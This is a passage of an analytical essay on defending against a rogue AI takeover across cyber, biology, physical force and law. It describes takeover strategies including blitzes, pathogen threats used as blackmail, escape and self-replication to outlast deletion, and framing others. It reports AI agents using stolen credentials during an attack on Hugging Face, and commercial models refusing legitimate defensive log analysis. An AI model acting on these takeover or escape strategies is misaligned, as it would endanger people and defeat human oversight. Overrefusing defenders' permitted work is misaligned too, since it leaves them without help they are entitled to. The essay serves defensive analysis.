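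The 30% could also rise quickly, because fairly small gains in reliability at each step compound over the whole attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% chance of completing them all would mean a 96% chance of completing each one. Improving that to 99% per step would raise the overall chance to 72%.

Results since April suggest that models are still improving. Mythos Preview had failed to complete Cooling Tower, the institute's simulation of an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the office network that came first. A newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Controlling industrial equipment would help a takeover attempt more than controlling an office network, because it lets an attacker cause physical damage.

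The institute also tracks the longest hacking tasks that models can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the faster trend implied, and the institute didn't know whether this was a single jump or the start of a new trend.

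These figures describe only how attackers are improving. The same skills help defenders find flaws in their own networks, so a doubling in hacking ability doesn't mean networks are half as safe. The institute plans to add monitoring and real-time responses to its simulations, which would give a better idea of whether attackers are improving faster than defenders.

### How well AI defenders do

DARPA, a research agency of the US military, tested the defensive side in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' automated systems searched open-source software for flaws the organizers had planted and wrote fixes for them. According to DARPA, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that the organizers hadn't planted.

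The challenge's results suggest that finding and fixing flaws can both be cheap, which would help defenders reach the lower half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's table, where they find most of the flaws in a system. But the results don't show how the cost of defense compares with the cost of attack, because nobody was trying to exploit the flaws that the systems missed or failed to fix. An attacker could use similar systems to search for flaws without paying to fix them.

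A smaller experiment did set AI attackers against AI defenders. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each on a hacking competition platform. In each match, two teams received identical machines with security flaws. Each team had one AI agent to defend its own machine and another to attack its opponent's. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, so neither side had a smarter AI. Teams lost points if their services stopped working.

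The 23 matches produced 46 results for attack and 46 for defense.

| Result | Teams | Share of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker broke into the other team's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender also kept every intruder out | 7 | 15.2% |

In a test by Balassone and colleagues, defending agents fixed flaws almost twice as often as attacking agents broke in. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the true rates were equal. The defenders' lead disappeared when they were also required to keep their services running. Of the 25 teams that fixed a flaw, 14 had some interruption in service. The defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw and broke something that had been working.

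Attackers got into only 13 of the 46 machines, so the last row doesn't mean that they beat 85% of the defenders. Most of the other defenders failed the strictest test because they hadn't fixed anything or because a service had gone down. Some of them were lucky that the attacker didn't find a way in.

The experiment also doesn't show that attack and defense are equally easy. When defenders had to keep services running, attackers led by about 4 percentage points, but there were so few matches that the true difference could be anywhere from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers. The comparison is a little odd, because fixing one flaw doesn't make a machine safe if it has others.

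A real conflict with a rogue AI would differ from these matches in several ways. Defenders began with full control of their own machines and knew that an attack was coming. Attackers had only 15 minutes, too little time for many of the longer attacks, and only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. Some of the researchers also worked for Alias Robotics, which develops the software that ran the agents, and the paper urges defenders to adopt software of that kind.

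The matches also used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, which came out in May 2025, almost a year before Mythos Preview. Newer defenders might break fewer services while fixing flaws, and newer attackers might need less than 15 minutes. The matches can't show which improvement would matter more.

The need to keep services running would probably constrain defenders most before they recognized a takeover attempt. A hospital won't shut down its computers every time a monitor raises a doubtful alarm. If its managers knew that a rogue AI was trying to seize power, they might accept a day without some of those computers in order to fix a flaw quickly. But defenders couldn't shut down services so freely against a blitz, because widespread disruption is part of the rogue's goal.

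## Is attack easier than defense in biology and the physical world?

Many researchers think attackers have a bigger advantage in biology than in computer networks, because vaccines are harder to distribute than software fixes. A software company can write a fix once and send it to millions of computers the same day, but workers have to manufacture, ship and inject every dose of a vaccine. Meanwhile, the disease copies itself, so an attacker has to start an outbreak only once. Starting it costs the same whether it reaches a village or a continent, while the cost of protection grows with the number of people.

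The defenders would probably have much more trouble delivering vaccines in time than paying for them. If each dose cost $10 to make and deliver, one dose for each of eight billion people would cost $80 billion. That could be thousands of times what the attacker spent, but it is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year.

### The cost of a late response

If an outbreak starts with one person and infections double every *d* days, there are 2^(*t*/*d*) infections after *t* days. An outbreak that doubles every three days doubles ten times in thirty days, so it grows about a thousandfold. Health workers who could have traced the contacts of 50 infected people would have about 50,000 infected people to trace contacts for if they started a month later.

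| Infections double every | After 30 days | After 60 days | After 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1,024 | About 1 million | More than the world's population |
| 6 days | 32 | 1,024 | About 100,000 |
| 12 days | 6 | 32 | About 320 |

No real outbreak could keep doubling every three days for 100 days. Infected people would increasingly meet others who had already had the disease, and frightened people would stay home. But the table shows why slowing an outbreak early is valuable.

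COVID-19 gives an idea of how long a response takes. The first known patients fell ill in December 2019, and the World Health Organization learned of the outbreak on December 31. Scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020. Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine 326 days later, on December 2. That was much faster than for any earlier vaccine against a new disease. It took most of another year for half the world's people to get a first dose.

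In 2021, governments and health organizations adopted the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorization and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. Better AI might speed this up less than one would expect. Moderna and American government scientists finalized the design of their COVID-19 vaccine two days after the genome was published, so an AI that designed one instantly would have saved only two of the 326 days between the genome's publication and the first authorization of a COVID-19 vaccine. Most of that time was spent testing vaccines in people and learning to make them in quantity.

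| Countermeasure | Time needed once an outbreak is known | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Air filters already in buildings | None | Somebody has to install them beforehand |
| Masks and respirators | Days from a stockpile, months from new factories | Many hospitals ran short in early 2020 |
| Tests | Days to design, weeks to produce in quantity | Scientists need the pathogen's genome first |
| Vaccines | 326 days for COVID-19, with a target of 100 | Human trials and manufacturing |

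### How much AI helps a novice

A rogue AI without robots would need people to do its laboratory work. It could recruit a trained biologist, but far more people have no training, so it matters how much AI can help them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. All of them could use the Internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had no AI. The staff who judged the results didn't know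 which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but even that could plausibly have been chance. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

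The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The participants' experience suggests why AI didn't help more. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands. The models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, mistakes that a novice can't easily spot. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

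A rogue AI would probably be more helpful than the trial's models, which are now more than a year old. It wouldn't wait for a confused student to ask the right question, and it could insist on watching through a camera. But the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. They also simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine them into a complete project. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is decent evidence that hands-on skill was still a serious barrier in mid-2025, but weak evidence about how long it will remain one.

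### Protection that is there beforehand

The case for the defenders relies mostly on measures that work before anybody has identified the disease or the attacker.

One defense is to make dangerous pathogens harder to build. Laboratories often order custom DNA from specialized companies, which can check the sequence against lists of known dangers and verify the customer's identity. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, suggested going further by having a few closely monitored companies make DNA as a service and preventing anyone else from buying a machine to make their own. He also suggested background checks for people who work in certain laboratories. But screening has to cover nearly every company, because if 95% screen their orders, an attacker can look for one of the other 5%.

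Air filtration tolerates gaps in coverage better, because each building that installs it helps a little. If each infected person infects three others on average, preventing half of those infections lowers the average to 1.5. An outbreak that would have grown a thousandfold in thirty days would then grow only about 13-fold. Filters also work against new airborne diseases, including any that an AI might invent.

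Genetic sequencing can help detect an outbreak sooner. Laboratories can read the genetic material in sewage or in samples from travelers and look for something new that is spreading, without waiting for doctors to recognize an unusual illness. If infections double every three days, finding an outbreak at a thousand infections rather than a million gives the defenders an extra thirty days, nearly a third of the time the 100 Days Mission allows for a vaccine.

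Stockpiles of respirators could keep society running in the meantime. Defenders wouldn't have to protect everyone equally well at first, as long as the people who run power stations, water systems and hospitals could keep working. If a reusable respirator costs $30, equipping 100 million of these workers would cost $3 billion.

Today, an attacker with a dangerous enough pathogen would have a large advantage. The record for vaccines shows this, and most buildings have only ordinary ventilation. The long-run balance is less clear, because several of these defenses are cheap for a rich society and don't have to be perfect. Aligned AIs could help by running the sequencing and managing supplies, but people and machines would still have to make and install the equipment.

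### Robots, weapons and data centers

A rogue AI that released a deadly disease before it had robots would kill the people it depended on to repair power lines, replace broken processors and deliver fuel. If it wanted to survive, it would first need some control over the physical world, or would have to use the disease only as a threat.

The defenders start with nearly all the physical force. Armies, police forces, factories and data centers belong to people. A rogue AI has to build its own, capture existing ones, or get people to give it control without realizing it.

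A rogue AI would need time to build robots. If it began with a thousand and doubled the number every six months, it would take more than six and a half years to reach ten million. If it doubled the number every month, it would take about 13 months. In either case, it would also need mines, chip factories and power plants, which are hard to hide from anyone who is looking.

Capturing machines is faster than building them, but captured machines would be less useful than they might seem. Factories contain several million industrial robots, but most are fixed in place. Military drones can move, though people still have to fuel, arm and repair them. A government that runs all its autonomous weapons on the same software could lose them all through one security hole, so it would be safer using several independent systems and keeping a large part of its forces under human crews.

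The owners might also give a rogue AI what it needs. In the comments on his strategy-stealing post, Christiano wrote that he was particularly worried about people handing resources to an unaligned AI that "seemed like a good idea at the time." A company that lets an AI manage its factories is doing nothing unusual, and the AI may run them well for years. Physical force is therefore a stronger barrier against a blitz than against a slow takeover, because a blitz leaves the rogue no time to earn anyone's trust.

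The Effective Altruism Forum essay *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* judges that biology strongly favors attack, but that the balance in physical defense is "context dependent." It says AI could help with physical defense through better surveillance, faster responses and defensive weapons such as lasers. It is uncertain, however, about how quickly governments can buy equipment. A ministry could take years to order a good defense against drones, even if an aligned AI designed it in an afternoon.

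A rogue AI is itself vulnerable through the data centers it runs on, which stand in fixed places and use so much electricity that they are hard to conceal. Defenders who know which one a rogue is using can cut its power without needing an AI cleverer than the rogue. Stopping the rogue is much harder if it has spread to thousands of ordinary computers. Vermeer chose to study an electromagnetic pulse and a global Internet shutdown partly because someone could in principle carry them out quickly and alone. But a pulse strong enough to disable a rogue's computers could also disable water pumps and hospital equipment.

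### What each side can afford to lose

Defenders might refuse to use a pulse even if it would work, because they have to keep people alive. The rogue may not care what happens to people. This difference leads to three of the weaknesses that Christiano identified in the idea that humans could copy any strategy an AI used: human fragility, recklessness and threats.

Once a rogue AI has robots to supply its computers and electricity, it can damage the environment people live in without harming itself much. The defenders can't copy this strategy, since poisoning the air would hurt them and not the rogue.

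For now, AIs are fragile too. They can't run without electricity, which people lived without for nearly all of history. Making advanced chips also takes a long chain of specialized factories and thousands of skilled workers, so a rogue AI that wrecked the world economy this year would probably lose its supply of new hardware. Human fragility favors the rogue AI only once it can do without human labor, which is another reason for defenders to watch who controls robots and chip factories.

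A rogue AI that expects its developers to delete it next week has little to lose by being reckless. It might try a plan with a 10% chance of bringing it to power and a 50% chance of destroying civilization. No sane government would accept those odds, so the defenders won't copy the plan even if they have the technical ability.

This matters most in a blitz, because a rogue AI that is slowly getting rich has a good position to protect and may be at least as cautious as people are. The most reckless rogue may therefore be the one least likely to win. That is reassuring about takeover, but a failed attempt could still kill many people.

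Threats let a rogue AI gain power without using a weapon. It could demand computers, money or immunity from shutdown in exchange for not releasing a disease. People would badly want to prevent a release, so even a small chance that the threat is real would put pressure on them. If they gave up 5% of what they still controlled each time, ten threats would leave them with about 60% of what they started with. Giving in wouldn't make them safe, because the rogue would still have the weapon afterward.

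A policy of never giving in to threats would remove much of the reason to make them, but governments often break such policies when lives are at stake. Better defenses are more dependable. Threatening to start an outbreak is less effective against a country with good air filters and full stockpiles, because its leaders can refuse without risking everyone's lives. A rogue AI also has to prove that it can carry out a threat, and the proof may help defenders find it.

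### Whether one domain is enough

Defenders often plan in layers, an approach safety engineers call the Swiss cheese model. Every layer has holes, but an attack gets through only if the holes line up. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* recommends this approach for AI but also gives a reason it might fail, called the "single domain theorem." If a rogue AI can win in one domain, such as hacking or biology, and that is enough for a takeover, the entire defense fails.

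The theorem is true almost by definition. If winning a domain is enough for a takeover, then a rogue AI that wins it has taken over, whatever happens in other domains. The theorem doesn't show that any such domain exists, which is the point people dispute.

The answer greatly affects the odds. In the table, a rogue AI attacks in four domains and has an independent 10% chance of winning in each.

| Domains the rogue must win | Chance of a takeover |
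|---|---|
| Any one of the four | 34% |
| Any two | 5% |
| Any three | 0.4% |
| All four | 0.01% |

In reality, the AI's chances of winning in each domain wouldn't be independent, because an AI clever enough to win in one would probably do better in the others too. Defenders still gain a lot if they can ensure that the AI needs more than one victory to take over.

The essay's example of a fatal sequence involves more than one domain. An AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do it again. The AI needs to succeed at every step, so defenders could stop it at any of them. They could also keep such weapons off computer networks, so that successful hacking would not directly give an AI control of them.

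Hacking alone seems insufficient for a takeover while people can still disconnect machines and run essential services by hand, but it would become more dangerous if they lost that ability. Physical force would be enough if a rogue AI had more of it than everyone else, but it is the hardest kind of power to get without succeeding at something else first. Persuasion might be enough on its own if it worked on nearly all the people in charge.

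Biology is the most worrying candidate. A pathogen that killed everyone would defeat the defenders permanently, even if the rogue AI then stopped running for lack of electricity. But the pathogen would have to reach people on remote islands and people with good respirators, which no known pandemic has come close to doing. A disease that killed a smaller share of people could still let the AI win if the survivors were too frightened or disorganized to resist, but the AI would then have to hold power over them. That would take surveillance, weapons or willing human helpers, so the AI would again need to succeed in more than one domain.

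Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is much more pessimistic. He expects that powerful good AIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios, partly because attack is easier than defense and partly because people won't trust the good AIs enough. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. A single domain where attack has a large and lasting advantage would strongly support his view.

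### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom offered a general reason to expect such a domain. He compared invention to pulling balls from an urn that can't be put back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition."

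That condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from secretly committing terrible crimes. The world has no dependable way to solve problems that need every country's cooperation. And people have a wide range of motives, so a few of them would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defined devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50% in world economic output lasting over a decade.

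Bostrom explains his worry about biology by comparing two imaginary weapons, each of which five people with moderate skills could build in a year. If the weapon were a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, since each group could destroy only part of one. If it were a disease, a single group could kill billions with one release, and Bostrom thought civilization would then probably last only a few years. If 100,000 groups could build the weapon and each had a one in 100,000 chance of wanting to use it, the chance that at least one would want to is about 63%. Rogue AIs would add to the number of possible attackers.

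We can't tell from the trial of novices how close the world is to that situation. A participant who attended every session spent 156 hours in the laboratory. Five people working full time for a year would spend about 10,000 hours between them, or 64 times as many, and might start out more skilled.

Bostrom considered the hypothesis an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, questions the popular belief that technology is making the world more vulnerable. People often warn that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or computers, but the post's author had never seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these. The post also warns that unlikely, extreme cases can lead to bad policy.

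The lack of a trend is a good reason to doubt claims that the danger is already rising. It is weaker evidence against a black ball, because one invention could change the situation before any trend appeared. For example, a record of deaths from nuclear weapons would have shown none up to July 1945, the month before the bombing of Hiroshima.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objected that the urn metaphor makes invention look random, when new technologies actually grow out of earlier ones in ways people can study. He thinks researchers could map possible technologies, find the dangerous ones in advance and avoid them, much as a good mechanic can find the part of a car that is likely to fail without knowing every part. Such a map would help defenders decide what to prepare for, but an attacker could also use it to find dangerous technologies,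 and a very capable rogue AI might be able to make its own.

Ćirković also proposed reducing the number of people who want mass destruction, particularly by opposing totalitarianism, which he thinks radicalizes many of them. Bostrom had already estimated that halving the number of such people might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because one willing person is enough for some weapons. Reducing their number would do even less about AIs that develop destructive goals in training.

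Bostrom's best-known remedy is surveillance close enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an attack. He described a wearable device with cameras and microphones, and calculated that at $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output. As a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out, he called this necessary only if someone discovers a biological weapon so powerful that a single malicious use could kill billions. Critics often miss this condition and take him to be demanding the surveillance now.

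A world can also stop being vulnerable if protection becomes good and cheap enough. Bostrom therefore wants societies to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, so that protection arrives first. He cautions that this won't be enough if attack keeps its advantage after both have matured. Attack may lose its advantage in the case of airborne disease, because a filter that removes nearly all particles from the air doesn't have to be redesigned for each new pathogen.

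## Would law and ethics keep defenders from doing what is needed?

The owner of a building can install an air filter without asking anyone, but fighting a rogue AI directly often means interfering with other people's property. Even if defenders find a rogue on a stranger's server and know how to delete it, doing so might be a crime.

A rogue AI can ignore law and ethics. It can use any computer it breaks into, pay helpers from hacked bank accounts, and blackmail people who won't take the money. An aligned AI's operators risk lawsuits or prison if they order it to break the law. Even if they accept that risk, they might lose the public's support, since a powerful AI acting outside the law would frighten people more than a weak one. How much these constraints handicap the defenders depends partly on who the defenders are.

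### Five kinds of defender

A defensive AI could work for a security company, the police, an army or a security service, or it could take over some of the work of government itself.

A security company has the fewest legal powers but can reach a great many machines. It may do almost anything on a client's computers if the client agrees, but very little on anyone else's. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers whose owners had chosen to run its software. That crash shows how much harm a trusted defender can do by accident, but a firm with the same reach could also remove a rogue AI from millions of machines in an afternoon without breaking any law. The firm couldn't follow the rogue onto a computer whose owner used a competitor's product.

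Police can enter property against the owner's will, usually with a judge's approval. But they can act only in their own country, and they need evidence of a crime. An AI that gained power by persuading voters, buying companies and winning contracts might leave no such evidence. Police often catch human plotters before anyone gets hurt, because planning a crime together is itself a crime. But such offenses depend on what the plotters intended, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that legal ideas about intent don't apply straightforwardly to AI systems. It also warns that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful when an AI does them much faster or on a much larger scale, so the law might not forbid them.

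An army can use force abroad within the laws of war, but democracies usually restrict what it may do at home. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally keeps the army from enforcing civilian law. An army's AI might therefore have more freedom to attack a data center abroad than one at home, although the country that owned the data center could treat the attack as an act of war.

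A security service can work in secret, including in countries whose laws it breaks. This would help against a rogue that watches the news to learn what the defenders are doing. If another government discovered the operation, it might retaliate as it would against an army. Secrecy also means few outsiders could notice if the service's own AI misbehaved.

An AI that ran parts of the state, or advised a president on every decision, would have the widest powers. It could use the police, the army and the security services together, and do anything the constitution allowed. Voters might not accept such an AI, even if it had a democratic mandate. It would also be uncomfortably close to having the power the defenders were trying to keep from the rogue.

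A company with a strong aligned AI could give it more legal freedom by handing it over to the government. That would help most against a blitz, because the rogue would break laws from the first hour, giving police and armies clear grounds to act. Against a slow takeover, even a government's AI might have to wait for the rogue to break a law. Legislators could change the rules, for instance by limiting how much property or military equipment an AI may control, but they would have to recognize the danger while the takeover still looked like successful business.

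### When the owner says no

The law is a much smaller obstacle if the owner of the affected computers wants help. A developer that has lost control of its AI can let defenders into its systems, and so can a company whose servers the rogue has hijacked. A rogue that rents its computers is also fairly easy to remove. Cloud companies' contracts commonly let them suspend a customer who threatens the security of others, so they may not need a court order to shut it off.

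An owner might refuse because they don't believe their AI is dangerous, and they would often be right. With the monitor that raised a thousand false alarms for each real one, an owner who ignored every alarm would be correct 99.9% of the time. A law that let outsiders shut down any AI after one alarm would mostly hurt innocent businesses. Requiring several independent checks first would be more reasonable. Meanwhile, the owner might go to court to keep the defenders out, and a rogue AI could use the time.

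Other owners might want their AI to take over. Some people think AI would govern better than humans do, or that somebody's AI is bound to take over and it might as well be theirs. The defenders would then face opposition from the owner as well as the AI, and the owner could hire lawyers. They might have to wait for the owner or the AI to break a law, and then rely on the police.

Owners could instead consent to a quarantine before any dispute. *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) describes an open-source platform that Nvidia announced in September for monitoring AI agents and potentially quarantining them. More than 100 other companies took part in the project. If companies that ran agents also agreed to let an outside body order a quarantine, that body wouldn't have to persuade a reluctant owner during an emergency. Insurers or large customers could require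 such an agreement without waiting for a new law, but an owner who wanted a takeover would refuse to sign.

### Cleaning other people's computers

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it, or to damage it on purpose. Deleting a rogue AI's files could count as damage, because the law's definition covers any impairment of data or programs. The Act exempts lawfully authorized police and intelligence work, but not victims who pursue their attackers.

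The attack on Hugging Face shows how easily a victim could break this law. The agents directed much of their attack from a machine that an outside company hosted for one of its users. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's explanation that it retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine during a "counter-intervention" to stop them. Unless the machine's user or the hosting company gave permission, a victim who collects evidence this way could be breaking the same law as the attacker.

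Governments have more room to act. Early in 2021, hackers used flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to plant programs that would let them return later. With a court's approval, the FBI deleted these programs from hundreds of computers in the United States by sending a command through the programs themselves. It also tried to notify the owners. The Justice Department announced the operation six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws. In a later operation, the FBI deleted PlugX, a spying program used by Chinese state-backed hackers, from about 4,258 American computers. That took nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025.

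These cases show that American defenders can lawfully clean a stranger's computer, but six weeks is a long time when agents can spread through a company in 13 hours. The courts probably weren't the main cause of the delay. A judge can approve an urgent warrant by telephone, and since December 2016 a single federal judge has been able to authorize remote searches of hacked computers in many parts of the country. Investigators also had to find the infected machines and test that their command wouldn't harm them, and aligned AIs could speed up that work. But the number of warrant applications could become a problem for the courts. According to Bomey and Sabin, researchers were investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents in September 2026. If 1% of those required a warrant, judges would receive hundreds of applications.

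Servers abroad are harder to reach because an American judge can't normally authorize a search in another country. Police have sometimes avoided this problem by taking over the server that controls a piece of malware. French police did this in 2019 with Retadup, which had mostly infected computers in Latin America. Whenever an infected computer contacted the server, the server sent a reply that disabled the malware, which let the police clean more than 850,000 machines without leaving France. In January 2021, eight countries together took over the servers that controlled another piece of malware, Emotet. German police used the servers to distribute an update that removed Emotet from infected computers, but criminals had rebuilt it by November.

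A rogue AI might not have a central server to capture. If it spread as independent copies, defenders would need legal access to each machine, and any country that refused to help would become a refuge. If defenders deleted every copy except the fraction *f* beyond their legal reach, and the survivors then multiplied at a steady rate, the rogue would return to its old size after log₂(1/*f*) doublings.

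| Share of copies out of legal reach | Doublings to recover | Time to recover if copies double weekly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 week |
| 10% | 3.3 | 23 days |
| 1% | 6.6 | 47 days |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 weeks |

Defenders can use that time to fix the security holes the rogue relied on, so a cleanup is worthwhile even if some copies survive. Governments may also cooperate more than they do against human criminals. Some tolerate hackers who attack only foreigners, but they would have less reason to shelter an AI that threatened everyone. However, the AI might offer one of them something valuable, such as military secrets, in return for protection.

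### Letting companies strike back

Some American politicians want to let private companies do more. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which Representative Tom Graves introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have let hacking victims enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or disrupt the attack. Victims would have had to notify the FBI first and couldn't have destroyed other people's data. Congress didn't pass it. In August 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced a bolder bill, which would let the President issue letters of marque against cybercriminals. Governments once used these letters to license private ships to attack their enemies.

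Schweikert's bill targeted scam gangs, and a rogue AI might not count as a member of a criminal enterprise. Still, a similar license could let thousands more companies join the defense, many of them with better AI than the police have.

The best reason for caution is that attackers often work from other people's computers. OpenAI reported that during the Hugging Face attack, its agents used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four outside services. They used one account as a relay and another to store data. A company that struck back at the relay would have damaged an innocent customer's account and left the agents running at OpenAI. A clever rogue could deliberately misdirect retaliation by attacking from a hospital's computers or making its attack look like China's. In the exercise Smith and colleagues described, the response depended on whom the participants blamed. If a thousand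 companies each guessed who was responsible, they could start several new conflicts before anyone found the rogue.

I think a narrower permission would help defenders more. A company could be allowed to observe an attacker's machine and copy evidence, while only the police could delete anything. That would help identify the rogue AI without letting every victim counterattack.

### AI that obeys the law

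An AI that has to respond in seconds can't wait for its operators to consult a lawyer, so its limits have to be set in advance. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed one approach, "law-following AI," in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2025. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarizes it, developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for.

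The proposal draws on the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. It developed on the assumption that agents have their own duty to obey the law. A manager who tells an accountant to hide the company's debts is asking the accountant to risk prison, and many accountants will refuse. An AI without that duty would give its owner an unlimited number of helpers that never refuse.

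Following the law would make aligned AIs safer to have around. A law-following military AI would refuse a general's order to arrest the legislature. But it would also refuse to delete a rogue AI from a stranger's computer without authorization, even if the rogue AI were about to shut down a power grid.

Courts have long recognized that an emergency can excuse actions that would otherwise be unlawful. In 1849, San Francisco's chief magistrate, John Geary, had a house blown up to stop a fire from spreading. The owners sued because they could have saved more of their belongings, and in 1853 California's supreme court ruled in Geary's favor. An AI that destroyed an infected server to protect a city might have a similar defense, but it couldn't be confident that a court would later excuse it. In 2001 the US Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts may accept a necessity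 defense that Congress hasn't provided.

Developers could let a defending AI break the law whenever it judged the emergency serious enough, but then its obedience would depend on its own judgment. A rogue AI or a dishonest operator could feed it false evidence of a catastrophe. It would be safer for legislators to write the exception in advance and for someone other than the AI to decide when it applies. The defending AI would then need a reliable way to check that an authorization was genuine, because a rogue could forge one as easily as it could forge evidence.

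### The models that refused to help

In July 2026, AI providers' policies hindered the defenders more than the law did. Hugging Face first sent the logs of the attack to leading commercial models for analysis. The logs contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a company under attack from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

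Reports disagree about which models refused. Fortune (2026) said Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused a large part of the work, while Bomey and Sabin named Anthropic's Mythos. Refusals did not hinder the attacking agents, because OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test.

A company without its own powerful computers might not have found a substitute so easily. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes refusals as a growing handicap for security teams during an incident. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told the reporters Soni and Singh that the situation put defenders at an "asymmetric disadvantage" and that he expected the gap to widen as open models improved. Some attackers already exploit refusals by putting text in their malware that is meant to make an AI refuse to analyze it, according to WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*. A rogue AI could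 do the same with every file it left behind.

Hugging Face stressed that it wasn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models. Removing them for everyone would help attackers too, so AI companies have tried to find out who their users are. Before the attack, OpenAI had already offered selected defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported. By July 21, OpenAI had brought Hugging Face into its program for trusted defenders. Anthropic runs a similar program, the Cyber Verification Program.

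Access has since widened for large institutions. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among those with access to the company's cyber models. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for giving defenders advanced AI before strong hacking abilities became widely available. According to SC Media's *OpenAI's Astra restrictions are another warning shot for security teams*, only members of a program called Daybreak Blue could still use GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

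Not every defender has benefited. In late September, TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reported that refusals were still driving security companies to run open models themselves. A small firm that discovers an attack on a Saturday night may not have time to apply for special access. But giving more firms access also gives attackers more chances to steal it. If 10,000 organizations had access and each had a 0.1% chance per year of having its login details stolen, attackers would gain entry about ten times a year.

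Governments can also take defenders' tools away. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (June 2026) reported fears that American security teams would lose abilities that Chinese developers and state-backed hackers were unlikely to give up. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack. Neither an AI company nor a government could easily switch off such a model.

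### Measures that hurt everyone

Some actions would be hard to justify even if a government made them legal. All three last resorts that Vermeer examined for the United States would harm or endanger people who had nothing to do with the rogue AI.

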